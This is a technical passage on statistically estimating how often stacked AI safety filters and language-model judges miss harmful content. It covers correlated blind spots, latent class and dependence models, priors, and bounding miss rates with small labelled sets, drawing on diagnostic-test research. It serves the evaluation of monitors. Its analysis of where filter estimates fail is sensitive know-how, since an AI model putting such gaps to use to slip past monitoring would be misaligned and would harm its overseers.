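The independence model underestimated the specificity of the culture, the one test whose errors were independent. This matches the three-filter algebra, in which shared misses make the estimated false alarm rate of the outside filter too high. When the dependence was among uninfected people instead, coverage was good for the culture's specificity but fell to 81% for its sensitivity.

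The small bias in sensitivity is only limited reassurance. Keddie and colleagues compared the estimates with the sensitivity for a median patient, but a miss rate averages over all patients. With their settings, the average sensitivity is about 63%. The dependence was also fairly weak, equivalent to a phi of about 0.17 between two blood tests' misses, and harm never makes up half of ordinary traffic, as infection did among their patients. Even with this weak dependence, all four blood tests would miss the same 6% or so of infected people. Multiplying four miss rates of 35% gives 1.5%, so even when each filter's estimated miss rate is nearly correct, assuming independence can make a veto stack's miss rate look like a quarter of its true value.

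### Is it worse to treat one filter as perfect?

Keddie and colleagues conclude that even when the errors are dependent, assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. In their simulation, treating the culture as perfect underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, because every infected person the culture missed was counted as healthy.

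The conclusion doesn't hold for sensitivity, the figure that matters most to a filter developer. For the blood tests' sensitivity, the intervals from the model that assumed a perfect culture contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the independence model. The culture seldom gave false positives and was independent of the blood tests, so the people it identified were close to a fair sample of the infected.

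Developers rarely have such a good reference for measuring a filter. Suppose a developer measures a filter against a judge that flags 65% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones. The filter actually misses 20% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the two are conditionally independent. The filter appears to miss 21% of harmful items if half of all items are harmful, but 94% if one in 1,000 is, because in the second case most of the judge's flags are false alarms that the filter correctly passed.

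Shared misses make the estimated miss rate too low. In the example with 1,000 harmful items, treating filter A as perfect gives filter B a miss rate of 7.5% (60 of A's 800 catches), the same figure that capture–recapture gave by assuming independence. It also makes the veto stack's estimated miss rate zero by definition. Capture–recapture's estimate of 0.56% is closer to the true 14%, but still too low by a factor of about 25.

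### Different miss rates in the two populations

Hui and Walter's design can fail even if the filters' errors are independent, because it assumes that each filter has the same error rates in both populations. Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between populations. The estimated sensitivity moved towards the sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, which supplies most of the positive cases.

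Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, found that the estimate is a weighted average of the two sensitivities only if one of the tests never gives a false positive. Otherwise, the estimate is higher than both or lower than both.

In the earlier pairing, suppose 2% of ordinary traffic and 40% of traffic from accounts under investigation is harmful. Many of those accounts were presumably investigated because a filter flagged them, so their harmful items may be of a kind that filters catch. Suppose also that filter 1 misses 10% of harmful items in the investigated accounts but 40% in ordinary traffic, that filter 2 misses 20% in both, and that each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items.

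With unlimited data, Hui and Walter's method would put filter 1's miss rate at 9%, below both of its true rates. It would put the veto stack's miss rate at 1.8%, when the true rate in ordinary traffic is 8%. If filter 1's two rates were swapped, perhaps because the people under investigation disguised their requests, its estimate for filter 1 would be 41%, above both. The error in ordinary traffic therefore depends on how the accounts were chosen, and the method would fit the data perfectly in either case.

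### Harm that comes in degrees

Items just on either side of a policy's line between harmful and harmless may differ very little. Torrance notes that raters are likely to misclassify the same cases near a cut-off, especially if they had similar training. If filters err in the same way, they would share misses just above the line and false alarms just below it.

Suppose 5% of items are blatantly harmful, 5% are borderline and 90% are harmless. Three filters each flag 95% of the blatant items, 40% of the borderline ones and 1% of the harmless ones, independently within each group. A two-class model has to split the borderline items between its classes, and its estimates are the same whether or not those items count as harmful under the policy.

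| | Prevalence | Each filter's miss rate | Veto stack's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 7% | 13% | 0.22% |
| Truth if borderline items are harmful | 10% | 32.5% | 10.8% |
| Truth if only blatant items are harmful | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |

The same estimate is about 50 times too low under a strict policy and more than ten times too high under a lenient one. If a developer tightened the policy without changing the filters, the true miss rate would rise but the estimate would not change.

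### What does the hidden class mean?

The model splits the items in whatever way best explains the filters' agreement, without using a definition of harm, and an analyst then labels one side "harmful". In the hearing data, the model assigned at least a 78% chance of impairment to anyone with two or more positive tests. Classifying everyone in that group as impaired wrongly labelled 42% of people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those who were impaired.

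*Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach* (Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues, 2005) compared the model's estimates of four radiologists' accuracy with estimates based on pathology findings. The radiologists had assessed from CT scans how far lung cancer had spread in 85 patients. The two sets of estimates differed markedly. Small-sample bias and errors in the pathology findings could explain some of the gap, but Bertrand and colleagues also concluded that the latent classes might be intrinsically different from the classes that pathology defines. They suggest that the model's estimates may reflect how well the radiologists agree more than how often they are right.

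When harm is rare, the group that filters agree on could easily be something other than the harmful messages. Suppose a million messages include 100 harmful ones and 10,000 innocent ones that resemble them, such as students' questions about pathogens. Three filters each flag 95% of the lookalikes, 70% of the harmful messages, and almost nothing else. The model's "harmful" class would consist almost entirely of lookalikes, so the model would estimate a miss rate of about 5% for each filter and about 0.01% for the veto stack. The true rates are 30% and, if the misses are independent, 2.7%. If the filters instead caught 95% of the harmful messages and 70% of the lookalikes, the model would overstate the miss rates. Reading a sample from the "harmful" class would quickly reveal the mistake, but it wouldn't reveal harmful messages that the filters had passed.

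### Are unlike filters independent enough?

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce this problem by using filters that work differently. Yang measured almost no correlation between the misses of a rule layer and those of a language-model judge. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), which simulates tests whose errors share a common cause, finds that ignoring the dependence generally causes little bias even when the cause has a moderate effect. An independence model may therefore be good enough to rank filters that work differently or to roughly estimate each one's miss rate.

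But with a single population the model needs three filters, and all three pairs have to be independent. Rules and a judge are only two filters. A probe could be the third, but if its developer trained it on the same kind of data as the judge, the two may still miss the same cases. A good fit doesn't prove independence either. *MetaBayesDTA* describes an analysis of a dementia questionnaire and the reference tests used to check it. The independence model fitted satisfactorily, but a model that allowed dependence fitted better and gave the questionnaire lower sensitivity and specificity.

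The filters' errors also need to be closer to independent when the claimed miss rate is lower. In the three-filter example, with a phi of 0.1 between the first two filters' misses, the veto stack's estimated miss rate is 1.9% when the true rate is 3.1%, an error that many developers could accept. If all three filters miss 1% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the same phi gives an estimate of less than one in a million when the true rate is about 11 in a million.

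## Can the dependence between filters be modelled?

Statisticians can build dependence into a latent class model in several ways. All of them keep the hidden label but replace the multiplication of probabilities within a class with a formula that lets filters err together. It is often impossible to tell from the verdicts which formula is right, and the choice can change a veto stack's estimated miss rate by a factor of ten.

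### Five ways to let filters err together

The most direct method adds a covariance term for a chosen pair of filters, as Dendukuri and Joseph did in 2001. If c is the covariance between the misses of filters 1 and 2 on harmful items, both miss with probability m₁m₂ + c and both flag with probability (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + c. The probability of each of the two patterns in which they disagree falls by c. The covariance can't exceed min(m₁, m₂) − m₁m₂, which restates the upper Fréchet bound. The analyst has to choose which pairs get a term and assumes that all the others are independent. For example, *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* studies four algorithms that screen hospital records, and adds terms linking the algorithm that reads diagnosis codes to two of the others.

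Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996) instead gave every item a number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that represents how easy the item is. Filter j flags a harmful item with probability

Φ(aⱼ + bⱼz)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The slope bⱼ sets how strongly difficulty affects the filter. For a given z the filters err independently, so this is Eckhardt and Lee's idea with a specific curve for difficulty. Averaged over all harmful items, the filter's sensitivity is Φ(aⱼ/√(1 + bⱼ²)). This random-effect model, also called a latent trait model, needs only one extra number per filter in each class, but it assumes that every filter finds the same items hard. It can't describe two rules that share some misses alongside two judges that share different ones, a limitation that Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear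 Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, point out for medical tests.

A multivariate probit model gives each filter its own hidden score for each item, and the filter flags the item if the score is above zero. Every pair of scores has its own correlation. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, explain that the random-effect model is a restricted version of this one, in which the correlation between filters i and j must equal bᵢbⱼ/√((1 + bᵢ²)(1 + bⱼ²)). With five filters, five slopes then have to produce ten correlations. (Correlations between scores are usually larger than phi. If two filters each miss half of the harmful items, a score correlation of 0.5 gives a phi of 0.33.)

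Log-linear models describe the frequencies of the patterns directly. Let xⱼ be 1 if filter j flags an item and 0 if it passes it. Within a class, the logarithm of a pattern's frequency is a constant plus

Σ λⱼxⱼ + Σ λⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The term λⱼₖ is the log odds ratio between filters j and k when the other filters' verdicts are fixed. This formula can't produce a negative probability, whereas one with covariance terms can, particularly when several pairs overlap. The usual version has no three-way terms, so it assumes that pairwise dependence is enough to explain every pattern of verdicts.

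The last option adds hidden classes, such as easy and hard harmful items, and assumes that errors are independent within each class. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, name this finite mixture approach and random effects as the basis of several recent methods. The choice between them can matter a great deal for a veto stack. Suppose four filters each miss 10% of harmful items and every pair has a phi of 0.25. If the items' difficulty follows a beta distribution, all four filters miss 0.8% of them. If 2.7% of harmful items are undetectable by any filter and the rest are equally hard to detect, all four miss 2.7%.

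### How many terms can the data support?

With four filters, the independence model leaves six spare frequencies, enough for at most six dependence terms. A model of every pairwise dependence needs twelve, because each of the six pairs of filters could share misses, false alarms or both.

| Filters | Spare frequencies | Pairwise terms for misses only | Pairwise terms for misses and false alarms |
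|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 50 | 15 | 30 |

Goodman's counterexample showed that having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Kruskal's condition guarantees one if filters 1 and 2 depend on each other but filters 3 and 4 are independent of them and of each other. The four filters then form three independent groups, so the analyst can apply the three-filter solution to filters 1, 3 and 4, then to filters 2, 3 and 4. Neither step uses the covariance between filters 1 and 2.

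In the earlier example with 10,000 items, filters 1 and 2 both miss 14% of the harmful ones. If a fourth filter is added with the same error rates as filter 3, the two solutions recover each filter's error rates correctly. With these rates, the covariance between filters 1 and 2 would be 0.0378 if their errors were independent within each class, but it is 0.0458. If the excess of 0.008 comes only from harmful items, dividing it by the prevalence of 10% gives c = 0.08. Adding the 6% expected under independence gives the correct joint miss rate of 14%. As a veto stack, the four filters miss 0.14 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.2%, of harmful items.

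### Two models that fit the same verdicts

This calculation works only if the analyst knows which pair is dependent. Suppose a second analyst thinks filters 3 and 4 share false alarms and everything else is independent. That model is also identifiable, and it predicts exactly the same frequency for each of the 16 patterns, but with different error rates.

| | Filters 1 and 2 share misses (true) | Filters 3 and 4 share false alarms |
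|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 8.4% |
| Miss rates of the four filters | 20%, 30%, 40%, 40% | 6.7%, 18.6%, 40%, 40% |
| False alarm rates | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10.9%, 10.9% |
| Phi for the dependent pair | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Veto stack's miss rate | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Cascade's miss rate | 77% | 73% |

Both models have ten unknowns and fit perfectly, so neither a goodness-of-fit test nor a penalty for complexity can distinguish them, however much traffic the filters classify. The second model also looks plausible, because a phi of 0.04 between two filters' false alarms is unremarkable, but its miss rate for the veto stack is too low by a factor of eleven.

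Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem. Choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing likelihoods or using other diagnostics may not reveal the mistake. According to an NIH summary of the paper, it is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". Albert and Dodd supported their findings with data analysis, simulations and results for unlimited samples.

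Adding a filter or two is unlikely to be enough to identify the right model of dependence. According to the review of this work in *Latent Class Analysis*, random-effect and finite mixture models gave substantially different estimates but were typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Erosheva and Joutard later found the same difficulty in simulations.

Link's example of four calls to one judge is an exact case, since it compares a finite mixture model with a random-effect model that uses a beta distribution. The two models give different miss rates for each call as well as for all four together. Each call misses 62.5% of harmful items in the mixture model and 75% in the beta model.

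### Can a test of fit find the dependent pair?

A common approach is to fit the independence model first and see where it fits badly. A residual correlation plot shows, for each pair of tests, the observed correlation between their results minus the correlation the fitted model predicts. A large residual is supposed to mean the pair needs a dependence term.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested this on 504,000 simulated datasets in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Each dataset had four tests. Only tests 1 and 2 were dependent, and only among ill people, with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. The prevalence was 20% or 50%, and the sample had 500, 2,000 or 5,000 people. The sensitivities and specificities were each 60% or 90%.

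| Tool | Flags tests 1 and 2 (dependent) | Flags tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation plot | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| Pairwise likelihood-ratio test | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| Pairwise chi-squared test | 10.3% | 49.5% |

The tools usually flag the wrong pair because fitting the independence model shifts the estimated error rates to reproduce the strongest agreement in the data, which makes the fit worse elsewhere. In one setting, every test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people, and the model predicted 86%. Tests 3 and 4 agreed on 82%, but the model predicted 79%. An analyst who responded by adding a term for tests 3 and 4 would make the same mistake as the second analyst above.

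Larger samples didn't solve the problem. With 5,000 people, the residual plots flagged the dependent pair 17% of the time and the independent pair 80% of the time. The plots worked properly in a few settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but there the independence model's estimates had little or no bias to correct.

Tests of overall fit check only whether something is wrong with the model, and they detected a problem in about two thirds of the datasets. But a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean poor estimates. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated four HIV tests, most of them very accurate, and the independence model fitted badly but gave unbiased estimates of the error rates.

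In the 2024 paper, Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest adding dependence terms one at a time and choosing among the resulting models with an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. This could help when the candidates differ in fit, but the two models in the example would get the same score.

### When the prior decides

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. It can include more dependence terms than the data alone can estimate, because the prior supplies the missing information. If the data can't distinguish between several sets of values, the prior alone determines how the posterior divides probability among them, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

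The simplest example has three filters and one covariance term, which gives eight unknowns but only seven free frequencies. Suppose filters 1, 2 and 3 judge the same traffic as before, and the analyst correctly assumes that only filters 1 and 2 have correlated misses but doesn't know how strongly. Each row of the table fits the frequencies of all eight patterns exactly.

| Phi between filters 1 and 2 | Prevalence | Filter 1's miss rate | Veto stack's miss rate |
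|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.29 | 9.1% | 13% | 2.9% |
| 0.44 (true) | 10% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 0.56 | 12.5% | 34% | 11.0% |

The verdicts rule out a phi above about 0.60, so the posterior can be narrower than the prior even though phi is not identified. A narrower posterior is therefore not good evidence that the data have determined phi's value.

Varying the prior is more informative. The analyst could fit the model with priors centred on a phi of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, then repeat all three fits with ten times as many items. If the data determine the veto stack's miss rate, the three estimates should move closer together as the sample grows. If they stay apart, the prior is determining the result, and the analyst should report all three estimates with the reasons for each prior. Agreement wouldn't validate the model, because both four-filter models above are identifiable and would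 pass this check.

A prior that looks neutral may still favour certain levels of correlation. Dendukuri and Joseph recommended a vague default prior for random-effect models, under which each slope b is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Cerullo and colleagues examined this prior, which implies a median correlation of 0.78 between the hidden scores, compared with 0.23 for the prior that Keddie and colleagues used. For the probit model, a standard prior on the correlations concentrates more tightly around zero as tests are added, even if its settings stay the same. An analyst can check what a prior assumes by simulating from it before looking at any verdicts and converting the results to phi or to the veto stack's miss rate.

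### Repeated verdicts from one language model

A developer can get many verdicts cheaply by repeatedly asking one language model the same question. Since the calls are interchangeable, a single correlation ρ can describe the dependence between any two verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* proposes a statistical model of this kind and tests it on judges that accept or reject answers to reasoning questions. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a filter's miss, and rejecting a right one to a false alarm.

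The only data for each answer are the number of acceptances among N verdicts. If errors were independent, this number would follow one binomial distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. The new model uses beta-binomial distributions, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. It has four unknowns: the share of right answers, the two error rates and ρ, which is taken to be the same for right and wrong answers. If ρ is known, three verdicts per answer are enough to identify the other three unknowns. If ρ is unknown, five are enough to identify all four for almost all parameter values. If ρ is exactly 1, no number of verdicts is enough, because every call returns the same verdict as the first.

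Four verdicts give four free frequencies, which matches the number of unknowns, but the paper proves that two solutions can still exist. In its counterexample, half of the answers are wrong, the judge accepts 15% of those, and ρ is 0.5. The same counts also fit a case in which 75% of the answers are wrong, the judge accepts 38% of those, and ρ is 0.71. If any one of the four calls could block an answer, 4.9% of wrong answers would get through in the first case and 26% in the second.

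The paper's experiment used seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, and human labels served as the ground truth. On the 150 answers from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. N verdicts are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. Asking the same model again therefore adds very little. As N grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, which is only 2 when ρ is 0.5. The models also rated each question's difficulty, but these ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation, so they are a poor substitute for a hidden difficulty term.

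Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the independence model's 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value, and the model always underestimated the sum of the two error rates. The beta-binomial intervals contained the true share in 90% of cases on the balanced set, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average. These wider intervals represent the uncertainty better, but they would be of little use for setting a safety threshold.

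The beta-binomial model doesn't remove all of the bias. In simulations with ten verdicts per item and a true total error rate of 25%, it underestimated that rate by 10 percentage points when ρ was 0.75 and by 19 when ρ was 0.90. The identifiability result, that five verdicts are enough to determine the model's unknowns, assumes that acceptance probabilities follow beta distributions, which those verdicts can't confirm.

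### When the structure is known in advance

The strongest argument for modelling dependence is that developers usually know something about it before they see any verdicts. Two judges that use the same underlying model are likely to share misses, while a judge and a list of text patterns, as in Yang's test, may share few.

Okkaoglu and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge in their 2026 study of log-linear models. They simulated four medical settings, three of them based on real data, and generated dependence in each using covariance terms, random effects or log-linear terms. They used samples of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 people, for a total of 36 scenarios with 1,250 datasets each. They fitted two models, the independence model and a log-linear model with terms for the pairs that were truly dependent.

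Knowing the pairs substantially reduced the bias overall, even when the data had not been generated by the log-linear formula. For four tests for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, the log-linear model was unbiased when covariance terms had generated the dependence. When random effects had generated it, the model overestimated the sensitivities by 3 to 7 percentage points in samples of 2,000. In samples of 5,000, that bias nearly halved, while the independence model's bias barely changed. Even the right model can need a lot of data. In a setting based on childhood tuberculosis, with five tests, the model that had generated the data overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 points at a sample size of 2,000.

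They also tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with shrinkage priors, which pull small terms towards zero. When dependence existed only among ill people, and the model allowed it only there, this did about as well as knowing which pairs were dependent. With five tests and possible dependence in both classes, the model has 20 dependence terms and 11 other unknowns, as many as there are free frequencies in the data (31). Only 78% of those fits converged, and only 43% to 59% did at the largest sample size.

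Cerullo and colleagues compared random-effect and probit models by simulating five tests for a condition with a prevalence of 20%. The table gives their main measure, the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points. The results are for samples of 3,000 people and sensitivities of 55% to 70%, and the ranges show how they vary with the priors used.

| True dependence | Independence model | Random-effect model | Probit model |
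|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
| One scale of difficulty | 12.4 | 5.6–7.2 | 5.9–6.8 |
| Widely varying correlations | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |

Ignoring real dependence made the estimates much worse, while modelling dependence that didn't exist made them only slightly worse. But when correlations varied widely between pairs, the random-effect model did worse than assuming independence, and worse with 3,000 people than with 300. Filters probably resemble this case, since Yang's pairs ranged from almost no correlation to a phi of 0.60. The probit model's good results also depended partly on its priors, which were centred close to the first test's true accuracy. A developer would need some reference labels to set similar priors for a filter.

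At least a fifth of the people in each study were ill. Harm is far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the filters' false alarms would add much more noise than there was in these simulations.

For a developer with two judges, a rule layer and a probe, a reasonable first model would let the judges share misses and false alarms and treat the other filters as independent. The developer should then refit the model with the probe also depending on the judges, in case the probe and the judges share blind spots. That would leave two independent groups, the rule layer and the other three filters. Kruskal's condition requires three groups, so the estimate could depend on the prior.

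An extra class could also represent harmful items that no filter can detect. But the verdicts don't determine the size of this class, so the veto stack's estimated miss rate would depend mostly on the prior for that size.

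## How far do a few labels narrow the answer?

When several models fit the same verdicts, the choice between them depends on the prior unless someone examines the items. Surprisingly few human labels can settle some of these choices, but not all. A developer can use a small labelled set to bound the miss rate without assuming anything about how the filters' errors depend on each other, or can add the labels to a latent class model so that the estimate relies less on the model's assumptions.

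### Limits that hold under any dependence

However many language models vote on each item, their votes alone leave the prevalence anywhere from 0 to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that outside evidence about a single filter's accuracy is enough to change this. Suppose labelled examples establish that a filter has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, and the filter flags a share q of all traffic. The prevalence p then satisfies

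(q + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ q/a

with 0 in place of a negative lower limit and 1 in place of an upper limit above 1.

Every flag is either a true catch or a false alarm, so q = ps + (1 − p)f, where s is the filter's actual sensitivity and f is its false alarm rate.

- The false alarms can't be negative and s is at least a, so q ≥ pa. Dividing by a gives the upper limit.
- s is at most 1 and f is at most 1 − b, so q ≤ p + (1 − p)(1 − b) = 1 − b + pb. Solving for p gives the lower limit.

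The proof uses only one filter, so that filter's correlation with others doesn't matter. With several filters, each gives a range for the prevalence, and the true value lies where the ranges overlap.

In the earlier example with 10,000 items, filter 1 flags 17% of them and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the developer knows only that these two rates are minimums, the prevalence could be anywhere from 7.8% to 21.3%. The true figure is 10%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula would return if the rates were known exactly. Minimums give a range instead because the filter could be better than they require. At a prevalence of 21.3%, for example, it would have no false alarms.

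The range is much less useful when harm is rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags about 10.8 items in 10,000, which puts the prevalence between 0.8 and 13.5 in 10,000. The upper limit is so high because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The lower limit falls to zero if the labels support a specificity of only 99.89%.

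Reviewing the flags solves both problems. If a filter's flags count only after a reviewer confirms them, its specificity is 1 (assuming the reviewer is right), so b is 1 and q is the share of traffic that is both flagged and harmful. In the example, that share is 0.8 in 10,000, and the prevalence is between 0.8 and 1 in 10,000.

For a yes-or-no filter, every prevalence in the range is possible, so narrowing it requires more information. Repeated verdicts on each item can help, because the harmful items can't have more flags in total than an equal number of the most-flagged items. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer ran a simulation with five verdicts per item and a prevalence of 65%, assuming an average accuracy of at least 70% in each class. The simple formula gave a range of 38% to 81%, and using the full distribution of flags per item narrowed it to 48% to 78%.

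### Three language models judge toxicity

The paper applies the method to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had each classified as toxic or not. Experts had determined the true labels, and 65% of the responses were toxic.

| | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
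| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so adding the weaker models doesn't narrow it. Neither does using the frequencies of all eight verdict patterns. The sensitivities and specificities in the table are estimates, so a careful analyst would replace them with lower confidence limits. Replacing all six at once widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. Keeping only the number of votes per response, without recording which model cast them, widens the original range to 34.8–73.1%.

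These older models also provide a real test of the independence assumption. Applying the three-filter solution to the eight verdict counts gives a prevalence of 51% and miss rates of 3%, 13% and 57%, but the actual miss rates are about 20%, 34% and 66%. By these estimates, a veto stack of the three models would miss 0.3% of toxic responses. It actually missed 14.2%, more than 50 times as many.

### From the prevalence to the miss rate

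If the system stopped C confirmed harmful items out of N items in total, its miss rate is

1 − C/(pN)

so an upper limit on the prevalence gives an upper limit on the miss rate. At least one of the three models flagged 558 of the 650 toxic responses. With a prevalence of at most 70.7%, a veto stack of the three misses at most 21%, and with the more careful limit of 74.4% it misses at most 25%. The lower limit on the miss rate is zero in both cases, because the 558 confirmed catches already exceed the lower limit on the number of toxic responses.

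This is a disappointing result, since the Fréchet bounds already limit the stack's miss rate to that of GPT-4 alone, 20.5%. GPT-4's false alarms are the reason, because they raise q and with it the upper limit on p. A developer who has reviewed the flags can do better by using only the filter's confirmed catches. If filter 1 made C₁ of them and its sensitivity is at least a, the traffic contains at most C₁/a harmful items, and

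veto stack's miss rate ≤ 1 − aC/C₁

Every harmful item that only the other filters caught raises C and lowers this limit. In the example with 1,000 harmful items, filter A caught 800 and the stack caught 860.

| Filter A's sensitivity is at least | Harmful items, at most | Veto stack's miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,143 | 24.8% |
| 75% | 1,067 | 19.4% |
| 80% (its true value) | 1,000 | 14.0% |

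The stack actually misses 14%, and capture–recapture, which assumes independence, had put the figure at 0.56%. The limits are loose, but they are true.

To measure the minimum sensitivity, the developer needs a representative set of harmful items, including ones that A misses. If both filters have judged those items, it is simpler to count how many got past both. Suppose A catches 80 of 100 such items, and 14 get past both filters. The lower confidence limit on A's sensitivity is then about 72%, and the formula limits the stack's miss rate to about 22%. The direct count gives an upper confidence limit of about 21%. The formula is therefore most useful when only one filter has judged the labelled items, perhaps because the developer added the other later and no longer has the text.

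Comparing two filters can sometimes replace labels. *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test* (Mattner and Mattner, 2012) compares two tests for a gut infection on 256 stool samples without knowing which were infected. The direct test applies a toxin assay to the sample, while the culture test grows the bacteria first and then applies the same assay. The direct test was positive on 26 samples and the culture test on 42. If the culture test raises no more false alarms than the direct test, which is plausible given how it works, the extra positives must reflect infections that the direct test missed. Under this assumption alone, the direct test misses at least 17% of infections, with 95% confidence. If at most 15% of samples are infected, the culture test's sensitivity is at least 21 percentage points higher than the direct test's.

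A developer could use the same argument to compare an old filter with a more specific new one. This gives only a minimum for the old filter's miss rate, so it can show that the filter is bad but not that it is good.

### Adding labels to a latent class model

Four years after their warning about the choice of dependence model, Albert and Dodd proposed "semi-latent" models, in which some items have reference labels but the true class of most items is hidden. According to the NIH summary of their work, labelling even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

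An unlabelled item contributes the usual two terms to the likelihood, while a labelled item contributes only the term that matches its label. In the EM algorithm, this means that its probability of being harmful stays at 0 or 1 through every E-step. If the developer chooses which items to label using only their verdicts and chance, the log-likelihood can be written as

log L = Σ n(x) log P(x) + Σ [h(x) log π(x) + g(x) log(1 − π(x))]

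Here n(x) is the number of items with verdict pattern x, labelled or not. Of these, h(x) are labelled harmful and g(x) are labelled harmless, and π(x) is the model's predicted harmful share for that pattern. The first sum is the likelihood without labels. It is the same for two models that fit the verdicts equally well, so the choice between them depends on the labels for patterns where their predicted harmful shares differ.

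The earlier pair of four-filter models shows how few labels this can take. Filters 1 and 2 share misses in the true model, and filters 3 and 4 share false alarms in the other. The table adds a third model, in which filters 1 and 2 share misses and 100 more of the 10,000 items are harmful but look harmless to every filter. All three models predict the same number of items for each of the 16 patterns.

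| | 3 and 4 share false alarms | 1 and 2 share misses | 1 and 2 share misses, plus 100 hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto stack's miss rate | 0.2% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful share where 1 and 2 pass but 3 and 4 flag (123 items) | 3% | 41% | 42% |
| Harmful share where all four pass (5,927 items) | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Labelling ten of the 123 items on which the pairs disagree would almost settle the choice between the first two models. If filters 1 and 2 share misses, there is a 96% chance that at least two of the ten are harmful. If filters 3 and 4 share false alarms, the chance is only about 4%. A random sample of all items would need about 300 labels to give equally strong evidence, because the pairs disagree on few of them.

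This strongly supports Albert and Dodd's finding, at least where the competing models disagree about items that at least one filter flagged. But the same ten labels are nearly useless for detecting the 100 hidden items. Those items more than triple the veto stack's miss rate but raise the harmful share in that pattern only from 41% to 42%.

### Which items to label

Only labels on items that every filter passed can measure a veto stack's misses directly. Labels on other patterns inform the estimate only through the model. Suppose reviewers in the example labelled every item that at least one filter flagged, more than 4,000 in all, and found 978 harmful ones. Without a model, any number of the remaining 5,927 items could be harmful, so the stack's miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 86%. If reviewers labelled a random 1,000 of those remaining items, they would find about 4 harmful ones if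 there were no hidden items and about 15 if there were.

The toxicity data show the same thing with real judges. None of the three models flagged 348 of the responses, and about 92 of these were toxic. If reviewers had confirmed the 558 catches and then labelled a random 50 of the 348, they would have expected to find about 13 toxic ones. That would have put the veto stack's miss rate between roughly 9% and 20%, compared with the range of 0 to 25% from the careful limits on accuracy. (Confirming every catch is a lot of work when most responses get a flag, but much less when harm is rare.)

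It makes sense to use a few dozen labels on the patterns where plausible models' predictions differ most, which can rule out the wrong forms of dependence, and the rest on items that every filter passed. When harm is rare, the second part takes many labels, for the same reasons that a direct audit does.

The priorities are different for a cascade, because any disagreement on a harmful item is a miss. In the model without hidden items, a cascade of the four filters would miss 770 of the 1,000 harmful items, and at least one filter flagged 747 of those 770. Labeling disagreements would therefore measure most of the misses, provided the filters run in parallel so that the logs record the disagreements.

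Choosing which items to label after seeing the filters' verdicts requires two stages. *Assessing binary measurement systems* (2016) proposes two-stage plans for factories, where checking whether a part is really defective can be expensive or destroy the part. The inspection system first measures a random sample of parts several times, and investigators then determine the true condition of only some of them.

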